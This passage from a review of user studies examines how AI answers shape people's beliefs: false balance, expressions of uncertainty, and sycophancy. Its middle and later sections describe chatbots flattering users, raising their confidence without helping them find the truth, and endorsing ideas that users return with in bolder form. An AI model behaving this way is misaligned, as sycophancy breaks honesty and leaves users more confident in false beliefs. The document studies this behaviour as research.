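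Most of the questions involved trade-offs between values, where ambivalence is often reasonable. Koehler's results show why the same approach is dangerous on settled questions. Readers can see little slant in an answer, or both sides can approve of it, even when it presents a false balance.

In personal quarrels, people may take an answer that favors neither side as implicit approval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition partly because people often read neutral replies this way. A model that lists both perspectives when someone describes a quarrel may leave them more convinced that they did nothing wrong.

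### Answers that admit uncertainty

*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people lose trust in ordinary facts and figures when told they are uncertain. Developers might have the same worry about a model that admits doubt. The five experiments involved 5,780 people, included one on the BBC News website, and covered topics such as migration and global warming. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements of uncertainty rather than numerical ranges.

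This is mildly encouraging for calibrated answers. A model could report that estimates of job losses from California's wage law range from about 0.3% to 3.5%. That is more informative than saying only that the effect is uncertain, and it may reduce trust less. However, the experiments used news-style reports, and readers may react differently when a chatbot expresses uncertainty about their own opinions.

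In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When the AI's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the AI and agreed with it less often. Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

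A less confident answer can still be persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the detail and confidence of AI answers in an experiment with 304 people. Detailed answers with medium confidence were associated with the largest changes in belief, so a developer cannot assume that adding "probably" to a slanted answer about the minimum wage will make it harmless.

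### When readers like what misinforms them

The medical experiment is the clearest case in which people trusted an AI less and did better. Batista and Griffiths (2026) report an example of the reverse in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sequences of numbers. An ordinary chatbot made people more confident in their guesses but less likely to find the rule, much as a deliberately sycophantic one did. People who saw random examples that fit the rule found it about five times as often.

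Examples chosen to fit a guess provide little evidence about whether the guess is right. If someone thinks the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and the real rule is "any increasing numbers", the sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both. They can discover the mistake only from a sequence such as 3, 7, 20, which fits the real rule but not their guess. Similarly, a model could give the minimum-wage user five accurate studies that found job losses, and she would become more confident without learning that other studies disagree.

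Liking a chatbot and learning from it do not always conflict. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain's participants did not rate the two sycophantic versions higher than the ordinary model. Commercial pressure may therefore do more to keep models as agreeable as they are now than to make them more so.

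A model can also get good ratings without influencing anyone. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a donation with an AI, another person or nobody. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy, more convincing and more sycophantic than the human advisers, but the three groups made similar donations. To find out whether an answer about wages informs people, a developer would have to test what they know afterwards, for example by asking them how much economists agree.

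### Weeks and months of use

Nearly all of these experiments measured people's reactions immediately. Naveed and Fain's discussions averaged 3.4 exchanges, and participants in the experiment by Fisher's team averaged about five interactions. However, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a short conversation in which an AI argued against a conspiracy theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and that the reduction was still present two months later. Each participant had only one such conversation, while many people now talk to a model every day.

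Regular use could make people better at discounting flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the chatbot did more to bring people closer together if they used AI at least weekly. The experiment did not assign how often people used AI, so frequent and less frequent users may have differed in other ways.

The effects of flattery could also build up over repeated exchanges. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a theoretical model in which a user suggests an idea, the AI endorses it, and the user returns with a bolder version. Even a simulated user who updates their beliefs perfectly rationally can become increasingly convinced of something false. The model shows that this can happen, but it doesn't measure how often it happens to real people.

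Users might lose patience with an AI that repeatedly disagrees with them and become less likely to accept its advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested for this among 55 experts whose AI always gave advice. How often the AI had disagreed with them did not predict whether they accepted its later advice, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

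Participants in experiments also have to keep using a model they might otherwise abandon. Outside the experiment, if the user asking about the minimum wage dislikes being contradicted, she can switch to a more agreeable assistant, and the better answer will then have no effect on her. To measure this, researchers would have to let people choose and change models over several months, then test what they all believe at the end, including those who stopped using the model they started with.
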